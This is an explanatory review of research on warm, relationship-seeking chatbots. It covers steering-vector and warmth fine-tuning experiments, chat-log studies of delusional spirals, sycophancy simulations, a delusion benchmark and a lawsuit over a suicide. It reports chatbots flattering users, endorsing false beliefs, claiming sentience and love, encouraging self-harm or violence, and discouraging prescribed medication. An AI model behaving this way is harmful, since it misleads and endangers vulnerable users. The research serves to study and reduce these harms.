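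A language model represents each fragment of text as a list of thousands of numbers, which it revises in layer after layer before choosing the next fragment. A steering vector is another list of the same length, added at one of those layers:

new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) controls how much of the vector is added to the model's list of numbers. If one number in the list is 0.8 and the matching number in the vector is 0.2, the result is 0.9 at λ = 0.5 and 0.6 at λ = −1. Small shifts like this across the whole list make the replies friendlier or more reserved without changing the model itself.

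To find the vector, the researchers collected pairs of replies to the same prompt, one relationship-seeking and one reserved. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made reserved replies more likely. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the model became steadily more relationship-seeking as the researchers added more of the vector, with little loss of coherence.

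### Four weeks at five doses

The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 90 per cent of participants finished, far more than in the voice trial, so dropout is a much smaller concern.

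The table compares everyone who had a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with everyone who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0), averaged over the month.

| Participants' rating | Difference, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected to and understood by it | +10.3 |
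| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when software displays too much emotion or claims to have lived a life.

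The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at a dose of about 0.28. If the curve holds for those models, making them somewhat more relationship-seeking would move them towards the dose at which people found Llama most appealing and grew most attached to it.

Memory had surprisingly little effect on liking or attachment, perhaps partly because a friendly manner made people feel remembered anyway. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version thought it remembered more.

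### Wanting more while liking it less

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell slightly with each session for the relationship-seeking models and rose slightly for the others. A company that compares two versions by users' first reactions would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy the friendlier one a month later, though users may still prefer it.

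Meanwhile, people became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with relationship-seeking models. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and in addiction the wanting can persist as the liking fades. Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as an early, mild form of this pattern.

The evidence that wanting rose is weaker than the evidence that liking fell. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They may have been sorry that the month-long study was ending without having grown steadily more attached. The steeper increase for relationship-seeking models was also only just statistically significant.

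To measure behaviour as well as self-reports, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing for the extra time a goodbye took. Even so, 44 per cent said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left at once. In a separate study of people who had used the AI only once, the odds of a goodbye were half as high, which implies a rate of about 28 per cent.

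People said goodbye to relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models about equally often overall, because many also said goodbye to the coldest model. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. Saying goodbye to the coldest model left 16 per cent of people feeling more negative about it, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other models.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23 per cent, wanting rose as liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency may be forming. If both trends were random, about a quarter of people would fall into each of the four combinations, so that share is not alarming by itself. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, about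 one more showed this pattern. Among those who also discussed personal matters, there was one more for every 11.

### Better moods, but no lasting benefit

Relationship-seeking models put people in a slightly better mood. Right after a conversation, their users felt about 2.5 points more positive than users of relationship-avoiding models. This difference shrank over the month.

Before and after the trial, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. Relationship-seeking models made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm.

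The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The personal group was no worse off than people who had used the AI only once, while the politics group was somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe emotional conversations as a possible missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. The comparison with one-time users is less reliable, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty.

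The trial's results may also not apply to people who use companions for hours, because its participants were paid adults from the general population and their conversations were short. An average effect of zero could also mean that some people benefited and others suffered.

### Training five models to be warm

As a side effect, the steering vector made the model much more sycophantic. In the researchers' benchmark tests, the average sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5, though both doses were stronger than any used in the four-week trial. Scores for knowledge and mathematics stayed fairly steady across the doses used in the trial.

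Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied this side effect directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen and two versions of Llama.

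The researchers asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions made more mistakes on all four topics.

| Questions | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
| --- | --- |
| Medicine | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

That is about one extra mistake for every 13 questions on average. The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. That range is above the average for every kind of question in the table, so it can only describe particular models or conditions.

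Some of the mistakes were not outright falsehoods. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model replies that they were and that the evidence is overwhelming, while the warm one replies that it is important to acknowledge that opinions differ.

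### Sadness and false beliefs

Test questions seldom resemble what people write when they confide in a chatbot, so the researchers added personal remarks to the questions. In some versions the user sounded sad, angry or happy. In others the user expressed closeness to the model, deferred to it, or stated a wrong answer as their own belief.

| What the user adds | Gap in error rate between warm and original models |
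| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 percentage points |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |

(The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.)

In one example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. When a question included a false belief, the warm models made about one more mistake in every nine answers than the original models.

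Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. This suggests the warm models were responding to a user who seemed to need comfort, not to emotion in general. Deference narrowed the gap, which is harder to explain.

### Whether warmth was the cause

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and test condition. The damage therefore came from the warm style, or from something that accompanied it, and not from fine-tuning itself. The researchers had run this test on only two models in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, and added GPT-4o for the published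 version.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who relied on these tests would miss the problem.

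It is less clear whether the rewriting preserved the facts. A warm rewrite may soften a correction even when the instructions forbid it, and a model trained on softened corrections would learn to soften its own. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 of the 3,667 rewritten messages with the originals, so they could have missed occasional errors. The cold models' results cannot rule this out, because a cold rewrite is unlikely to soften corrections.

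Asking for warmth in a system prompt also increased errors, though less consistently. In the worst cases, where users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by 14 points in Qwen and 12 in the larger Llama. Because prompting involves no retraining, faulty rewrites are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Warmth and agreement may go together in the human writing that models learn from, since people often avoid contradicting friends to spare their feelings.

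The GPT-4o update became flattering after OpenAI rewarded it for users' approval. Ibrahim and colleagues used no approval signal, and their models still became more sycophantic. So a company that stopped training on thumbs-ups could still make its chatbot sycophantic by giving it a friendly personality.

### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

These results do not show that warmth must reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for both at once, or training it on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They had not tried either method, and call it an open question whether such methods can preserve both qualities.

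Kirk and colleagues' sycophancy result comes closest to an independent replication. They used a different method and also found that test scores held steady while the models agreed with users more. Both teams worked with models that are now old, and neither used the more elaborate training that large companies do. ChatGPT now lets users adjust its warmth, so outside researchers could ask it the same factual questions at each setting and see whether errors increase with warmth.

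### Where a bond and a false belief meet

Together, the two experiments support the claim that making a chatbot warmer can both strengthen a user's bond with it and make it worse at correcting false beliefs. Critics of human-like chatbots make a slightly different argument, that the bond itself makes false beliefs harder to correct. Someone who feels low and has begun to believe something untrue may prefer the warm model to a plain one, feel more understood by it, and be sorry when the conversation ends, but the warm model is also less likely to correct the belief.

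Users' closeness to the model may contribute little to the errors. When users in the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues expressed closeness, the gap in errors between the warm and original versions did not change significantly. Warmth alone may not persuade people either, since Cheng and colleagues found that a warm reply was no more convincing than a neutral one with the same message. These findings suggest that the danger lies mainly in what a warm model agrees to.

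No experiment has yet measured both effects in the same people. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without users, and the main results from Kirk and colleagues cover users' feelings more than their factual beliefs. In the political conversations in the Kirk study, the steered model argued for one side, and the researchers planned to report separately whether it had changed people's minds.

In the published results, people who had used a relationship-seeking model for a month rated AI systems about 5 points out of 100 more likely to be truly conscious than people who had used a relationship-avoiding one. Most still thought AI was not conscious, and a single session had no such effect. The shift is far from a delusion, but it happened in ordinary adults after at most about three hours of conversation, and nobody had tried to persuade them.

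### Whether "attachment" is the right word

Kirk and colleagues call their measures markers of attachment. In psychology, an attachment bond has four functions, and the trial measured only some of them.

| Function of an attachment bond | Closest measure in the trial |
| --- | --- |
| Wanting to stay close | Intention to seek AI companionship |
| A safe haven in distress | Wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions |
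| A secure base from which to explore the world | None |
| Distress at separation | Sadness that the week's conversations were over |

The matches are loose, because being sorry that a pleasant daily chat has ended is much milder than the distress of a child who has lost sight of a parent or an adult whose partner has left. The trial shows that a warmer model can produce some elements of attachment within a month, but not that participants became attached in the full sense.

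A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reached a similar conclusion about earlier research. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of social robots and chatbots. Participants had formed bonds that mattered to them, but the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not enough to count as addiction, which would require signs such as losing control over use, neglecting other priorities, or continuing despite real harm.

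The review also has weaknesses. The records of its original search had not survived, so the team rebuilt the set of studies by checking each one against published records, and they do not claim that the set is complete. Two of the 12 studies were preprints. The review also mostly reveals a gap in measurement. If researchers seldom test for the four functions, their studies cannot show whether users have an attachment. Some of the people who mourned GPT-4o said they had sought comfort from it and suffered when it was gone.

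Better questionnaires would help only if they measured the right thing. The new AI Attachment Scale covers closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for the AI, according to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial. A person could score highly on all three without turning to the chatbot in distress or missing it afterwards. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some measures of dependence may fail to separate emotional dependence from practical dependence, such as a programmer's reliance on a chatbot for code.

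The editorial proposes inflexibility as the warning sign, meaning that a person's life is disrupted because they repeatedly cannot adapt when a particular AI relationship changes. The proposal is untested, but it would not treat strong bonds that do people good as warning signs.

### What lonely people gain

There is reasonable evidence that companions relieve loneliness for a while. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026) summarises experiments in which people felt less lonely after a brief chat with a companion, by about as much as after a conversation with a human. That is a real benefit for someone with nobody to ring at night. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. The survey cannot show how they would have felt without the app.

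Longer-term findings are less encouraging. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, according to Moen, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. Loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other, but something else, such as a divorce or a long illness, could also increase both over the same months.

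A paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* raises a similar concern about confiding. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), users who confided most in their AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. The blog presents this as evidence that confiding in a chatbot does harm, but the link could also arise because people in the most trouble have the most to confide.

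A chatbot can bring short-term relief without lasting improvement. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in one trial, but they studied the general population and compared the warm chatbot with a colder one. That comparison would not reveal a benefit to lonely people if warm and cold models helped them equally. To test for one, researchers would need to recruit lonely people and randomly give them a warm model, a plain one or no chatbot for several months. The three-week companion trial described earlier was too short and too small to settle the question.

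## What chat logs show about delusional spirals

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who said the conversations had harmed them. On average, the chatbot endorsed a delusional idea in 29 per cent of its messages. The logs show a lot about how such conversations go, but not how often chatbots cause delusions.

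### Nineteen people and their chatbots

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers recruited people through a survey advertised on social media and by word of mouth. They also received logs from the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, that their software couldn't read, or that showed no sign of delusions.

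Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. One user began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing. Another wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. One person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

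Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person supplied 31 per cent of all the messages, while five people supplied only one conversation each, perhaps the one in which the delusional spiral occurred. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81 per cent of messages came from chats with GPT-4o and 12 per cent from chats with GPT-5.

### How often the chatbot agreed, claimed feelings or professed love

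After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as claim that the chatbot has emotions. There were 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each one from 0 to 10 for how well it matched each code. A message counted as a match if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

The researchers then checked 560 of these labels themselves. The model agreed with the majority of three human raters 78 per cent of the time. It flagged 116 messages that the raters rejected and missed only 8 that they accepted. The published rates are therefore probably too high, though some are much more reliable than others.

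| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Checked flags that raters confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Called the user or their ideas historically or cosmically important | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusional idea | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

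The shares are averages of each person's rate, so someone with 100 messages counts as much as someone with 100,000. If all the messages are pooled instead, the chatbot expressed romantic interest in about 21 per cent of them, presumably because some of the heaviest users had romantic conversations.

Users endorsed delusional ideas in 15.5 per cent of their messages, about half the chatbot's rate. Chatbots tend to write longer messages than users, which leaves more room for at least one delusional statement, so the difference in rates doesn't show that the chatbot was leading them.

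### Longer conversations and replies to people in crisis

The researchers also compared how many messages followed each kind of message with how many followed other messages at the same relative position in a conversation. More than twice as many followed when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and over 50 per cent more followed when the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

This could mean that professions of love keep people talking, but the calculation also compares different people with each other. Someone who spends whole evenings in romantic role-play will have longer conversations, with more professions of love, than someone who asks quick questions about spreadsheets. Some users also feared losing "their" chatbot and invented rituals to carry its personality from one session to the next, so they had a good reason to stay in the same conversation. The paper concludes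 that relationship themes "promoted" very long conversations, which is more than this analysis can establish.

Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. In 56 per cent of these cases, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help within its next few messages, and in 10 per cent it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in 17 per cent of cases and encouraged it in 33 per cent. (The paper also gives 17 per cent for encouragement in one place, probably by confusion with the figure for discouragement.)

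The rates at which chatbots encouraged violence or self-harm are uncertain. Human raters checked ten chatbot replies flagged as encouraging violence and ten flagged as encouraging self-harm, and confirmed only three of each. Only two users wrote five or more violent messages, and only three wrote five or more suicidal ones. The percentages therefore describe chatbot behaviour with a handful of people, though even one reply encouraging a person in crisis to act is serious.

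### What volunteers' logs leave out

Everyone in the study had reported harm and shown signs of delusion, so the logs can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users have such experiences. The study also had no comparison group, and chatbots may praise people in 65 per cent of messages in healthy conversations too. If they do, praise alone would not explain why these 19 people came to harm. To find out what was different, researchers would need logs from people who used the same models just as heavily without becoming deluded.

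The logs are also of little use for studying the effects of voice. Moore and colleagues analysed written transcripts, which don't capture tone or laughter, and did not report how many of the conversations were spoken. The evidence on voice and delusions comes from individual cases, such as that of Jonathan Gavalas, who used Google's Gemini Live.

A larger collection of reports has similar limits. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project, about half of them written by relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 55 per cent of the accounts described delusions. About half of those mentioned the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious.

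Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. That period started with the flattering GPT-4o update and the introduction of memory across ChatGPT conversations. However, more people were using chatbots by then, and press coverage may have prompted people to report recent cases. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early warning signal, not evidence of prevalence or cause.

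### From practical use to withdrawal

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose how ordinary use could lead to a delusion. The process begins much like the path from trust to attachment that Akbulut and colleagues described, and can be set out in six steps.

1. A person uses a chatbot for something practical and comes to trust it because it is useful.
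2. They start to disclose personal matters, including odd ideas that they might not tell a friend.
3. They feel understood, and some begin to treat the chatbot as a being with a mind.
4. The chatbot validates an unusual idea that a friend or clinician might have gently questioned.
5. The person and the chatbot elaborate the idea together. The chatbot can fabricate supporting details, and neutral events begin to seem full of personal meaning.
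6. The person withdraws from other people and often sleeps less. They now hear fewer objections and have more time for the chatbot.

One man described in the paper asked ChatGPT for help with his son's assignment. Over the next three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, grew paranoid and had trouble sleeping. He had no previous psychiatric diagnosis.

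*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) focuses on what the chatbot contributes to the middle steps. The chatbot adopts the user's vocabulary and style, produces material about that user, and validates it. In one case the paper cites, a user asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages, and it claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. ChatGPT supplied these connections, whereas someone looking for secret messages in a television programme has to invent them alone.

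There is some evidence for each step, but it comes from different people. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026) reports interviews with nine people, who had often started with practical tasks and drifted towards emotional support or role-play. The chat logs contain many examples of validation and elaboration, and training a model to be warm can by itself make it agree with false beliefs more often. The evidence for withdrawal is mostly what people remember. Isolation appears in 57 per cent of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, but the form for relatives asked about it directly, which probably raised the figure. None of these studies followed people from the beginning, so they can't show how many users feel understood by a chatbot but never go on to the later steps.

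### Why ten agreements can feel like proof

Repeated agreement can mislead even someone who reasons carefully, if they are wrong about why the chatbot agrees. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a belief after a reply:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the idea is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she has made a major discovery in physics, which is odds of 1 to 99. She assumes the chatbot would agree with a true idea 90 per cent of the time and with a false one 45 per cent of the time, so each agreement doubles her odds. Her belief reaches 24 per cent after five agreements and 56 per cent after seven. After ten, the odds are 1,024 to 99, or about 91 per cent.

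If the chatbot agrees with everything, however, the chance of agreement is 100 per cent whether the idea is true or false. The ratio is 1, so the replies provide no evidence and don't change the odds. Her arithmetic was right, but she should still give her discovery a 1 per cent chance, no matter how many times the chatbot agrees.

Some suspicion at the start would have protected her. If she had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the chatbot agrees with everything, ten agreements in a row would mostly have persuaded her that it does, and her belief in the discovery would have risen only to about 1.3 per cent.

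Doubling the odds each time is also justified only if each agreement is independent of the earlier ones. But chatbots usually receive the earlier conversation with each new message, so a model that has already called the discovery brilliant is likely to do so again.

### Sycophancy and the ideal reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to study this problem. The simulated user starts undecided about a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the user voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence and reports one.

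An impartial chatbot picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, making it up if necessary. Each report that favours one side multiplies that side's odds by 1.5, so an undecided user needs 12 more reports for the false side than for the true one to become 99 per cent sure of it. The researchers counted reaching that level of certainty in the false side as a catastrophic spiral.

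The chatbot can reinforce a false opinion without aiming to persuade the user of anything in particular. If a few early reports happen to favour that opinion, the user voices it more often, and the chatbot then supplies more support for it.

Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became more common as the share of sycophantic replies rose, and even a 10 per cent share made a measurable difference. Half of the users ended up sure of the falsehood when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

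The researchers then tried two remedies. Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced spirals but didn't end them, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped a lot. Warned users were most at risk from a moderately sycophantic chatbot, because they soon noticed an extreme one and stopped believing it. Even with both remedies, spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot. The researchers suspect that a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect than made-up ones.

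The word "ideal" in the title needs qualification. The unwarned users update their beliefs perfectly but wrongly assume the chatbot is impartial. The simulated users also have no other source of information, so they most resemble a person who has already withdrawn from friends and family. Enough good evidence would change their minds, whereas a clinical delusion resists such evidence. The simulations therefore explain how a reasonable person could become very confident of something false, but not why some people stay certain after others have shown them the error.

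### Who influences whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of feedback in the logs of the same 19 people. They built a statistical model that uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether each new message will endorse a delusion. In the model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and its effect fades over time.

| Direction of influence | Turns until half the effect is gone | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
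| --- | --- | --- |
| User's messages on the chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User's messages on the user's later ones | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot's messages on its own later ones | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded so quickly that its average over the whole conversation was small. The largest average effect was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. If this is right, developers need to test both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing delusions and whether it can recover after endorsing one.

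The model fitted the logs much worse when it assumed that the chatbot had no influence on the user. That is consistent with a feedback loop but doesn't prove one. If a user is becoming manic over an afternoon, their messages will grow more delusional whatever the chatbot writes, and the chatbot's earlier agreement will still predict those later messages. The labels could also create some apparent influence. The software that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so it may have been more likely to label a vague remark delusional if it followed a plainly delusional reply.

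### Whether illness comes first

Olisaeloka and colleagues accept that the illness could come before the heavy chatbot use, the reverse of the order they propose. People who are becoming manic sleep little, talk a great deal and have grand ideas, and a chatbot is available at four in the morning, when few people are. Their heavy use would then be a symptom of the illness, though it might also make the illness worse.

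Delusions have also long involved technology. In 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described how some people with schizophrenia believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, and later patients had similar beliefs about radio, television and satellites. Some people who now have delusions about chatbots might otherwise have had them about something else. Augustin and colleagues reply that a chatbot, unlike a radio, helps to build the belief. They propose that this is a real change but say it is still an open question whether it is a new mechanism.

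Figures on previous mental illness are incomplete. The Human Line Project collected 185 accounts, of which 32 per cent mentioned a previous mental illness, but the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about it. Among people reporting their own experience, 55 per cent had a psychiatric diagnosis and 8 per cent had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Most of this group had no known history of psychosis, but many were not in good mental health when they started using chatbots.

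*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which the doctors could read part of the patient's conversation with GPT-4o. The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He talked at length to GPT-4o and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it.

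The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It played down the possibility that he was manic, even after he had gone to hospital, and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

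Doctors detained him under mental health law. He then agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan barred him from using ChatGPT. He improved considerably over two weeks, but he was also sleeping, taking medication and no longer using recreational drugs, so nobody can tell how much the ban helped. Shah and Morrin consider the recreational drugs a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot. There is stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed to a separate harm, his refusal of treatment, because he gave its advice as a reason.

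The chatbot's role is just as hard to isolate in an earlier case. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she wasn't crazy. She had been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants. She relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic medication.

### How common the problem is

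The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The estimate includes everyone whose messages contain such signs, whatever the cause. Among 800 million people, many would be having an episode of psychosis or mania in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist. Someone who had been ill for years and mentioned, while asking ChatGPT for a recipe, that the neighbours were spying on them could be part of the 0.07 per cent, even if the chatbot responded appropriately. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to find out how many of these people became ill, or more seriously ill, because of the chatbot, by comparing them with similar people who didn't use one.

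The figure is uncertain even as a count of people with symptoms, because OpenAI used software to detect something very rare. If 300 in every million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the software found them all but also wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of everyone else, it would report about 700 people per million, or 0.07 per cent. More than half of them would be false alarms. The software could also miss people who are ill but don't mention their beliefs to ChatGPT.

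Hospital records give a much smaller number. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a review of clinical notes from a Danish psychiatric service that found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often delusions, suicidality and self-harm. The review may undercount such patients because it could only find cases in which the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down.

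### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Clinicians disagree about what to call these cases. Olisaeloka and colleagues use "AI psychosis" because doctors, researchers and the public already recognise it. They stress that the term is provisional and doesn't correspond to any existing diagnosis.

One objection to the term "AI psychosis" is that psychosis usually refers to a group of symptoms that includes hallucinations and disorganised thought, while most people in the reported cases had only delusions. Moore and colleagues, whose team includes a psychiatrist, therefore prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a diagnosis. Another objection is that "AI psychosis" suggests AI was the cause. Augustin and colleagues use the term "AI-associated delusions", but only for persistent false beliefs that a person builds up through sustained interaction with AI.

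They also draw on other researchers' classification of the roles a chatbot can play. It may set off symptoms in a previously healthy person, amplify an existing illness, help to write a harmful story, or be the subject of the delusion. These distinctions matter for treatment and for blame. The man in Shah and Morrin's report had a drug-induced manic episode that a chatbot then encouraged. He called it a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis", which is probably more accurate than any of the shorter names. A patient who believes that ChatGPT is spying on them, however, may never have used it.

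### How newer models answer the same users

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested other models by replaying real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions. It used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had behaved in a particular way, such as endorsing a delusion. The model being tested received the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which another model scored. The test then moved on to the user's next message, with the original chatbot's reply in the conversation instead of the new one.

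| Replies from | Delusional content | Relationship claims | Facilitates harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original chatbots | 86% | 67% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% | 36% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 11% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% | 53% | 12% |

The original chatbots look especially bad because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbots had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, but it did much better when it answered the same messages again. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's second attempt, and GPT-5.4 still does much better. However, an OpenAI model did the scoring and might have been lenient towards other OpenAI models.

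Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 made relationship claims in 27 per cent of its replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A small Qwen model rarely produced delusional content, but it discouraged harm in only 5 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5.4.

Chatbot responses became less safe in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30 to 41 per cent. GPT-5.4 also produced delusional content more often as they added earlier messages. Most safety tests use short conversations and would miss this.

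The replays put each model into a conversation that another chatbot had already led astray. This is a good test of whether a model can recover, but some models might never have let the conversation get that far. The users' messages were also fixed, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed anyone's mind. The researchers tested the models through the API, without memories from other conversations. Kirgis and colleagues found that a model can behave differently through the API than in the app. The test did not include GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later.

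## The lawsuit over Google's emotion-sensing voice mode

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who often spoke aloud to Google's Gemini, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after about two months of conversations with the chatbot. On 4 March 2026 his father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in *Gavalas v. Google*. He alleges that Google designed Gemini to make users emotionally dependent and that this design led to his son's death. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

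### From travel plans to imagined missions

Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel planning, according to *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026). He was going through a divorce. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) draws on chat transcripts as well as the complaint. Early on, Gavalas wrote that he was upset about problems with his wife, and Gemini responded sympathetically. The conversation soon turned to whether AI could be sentient.

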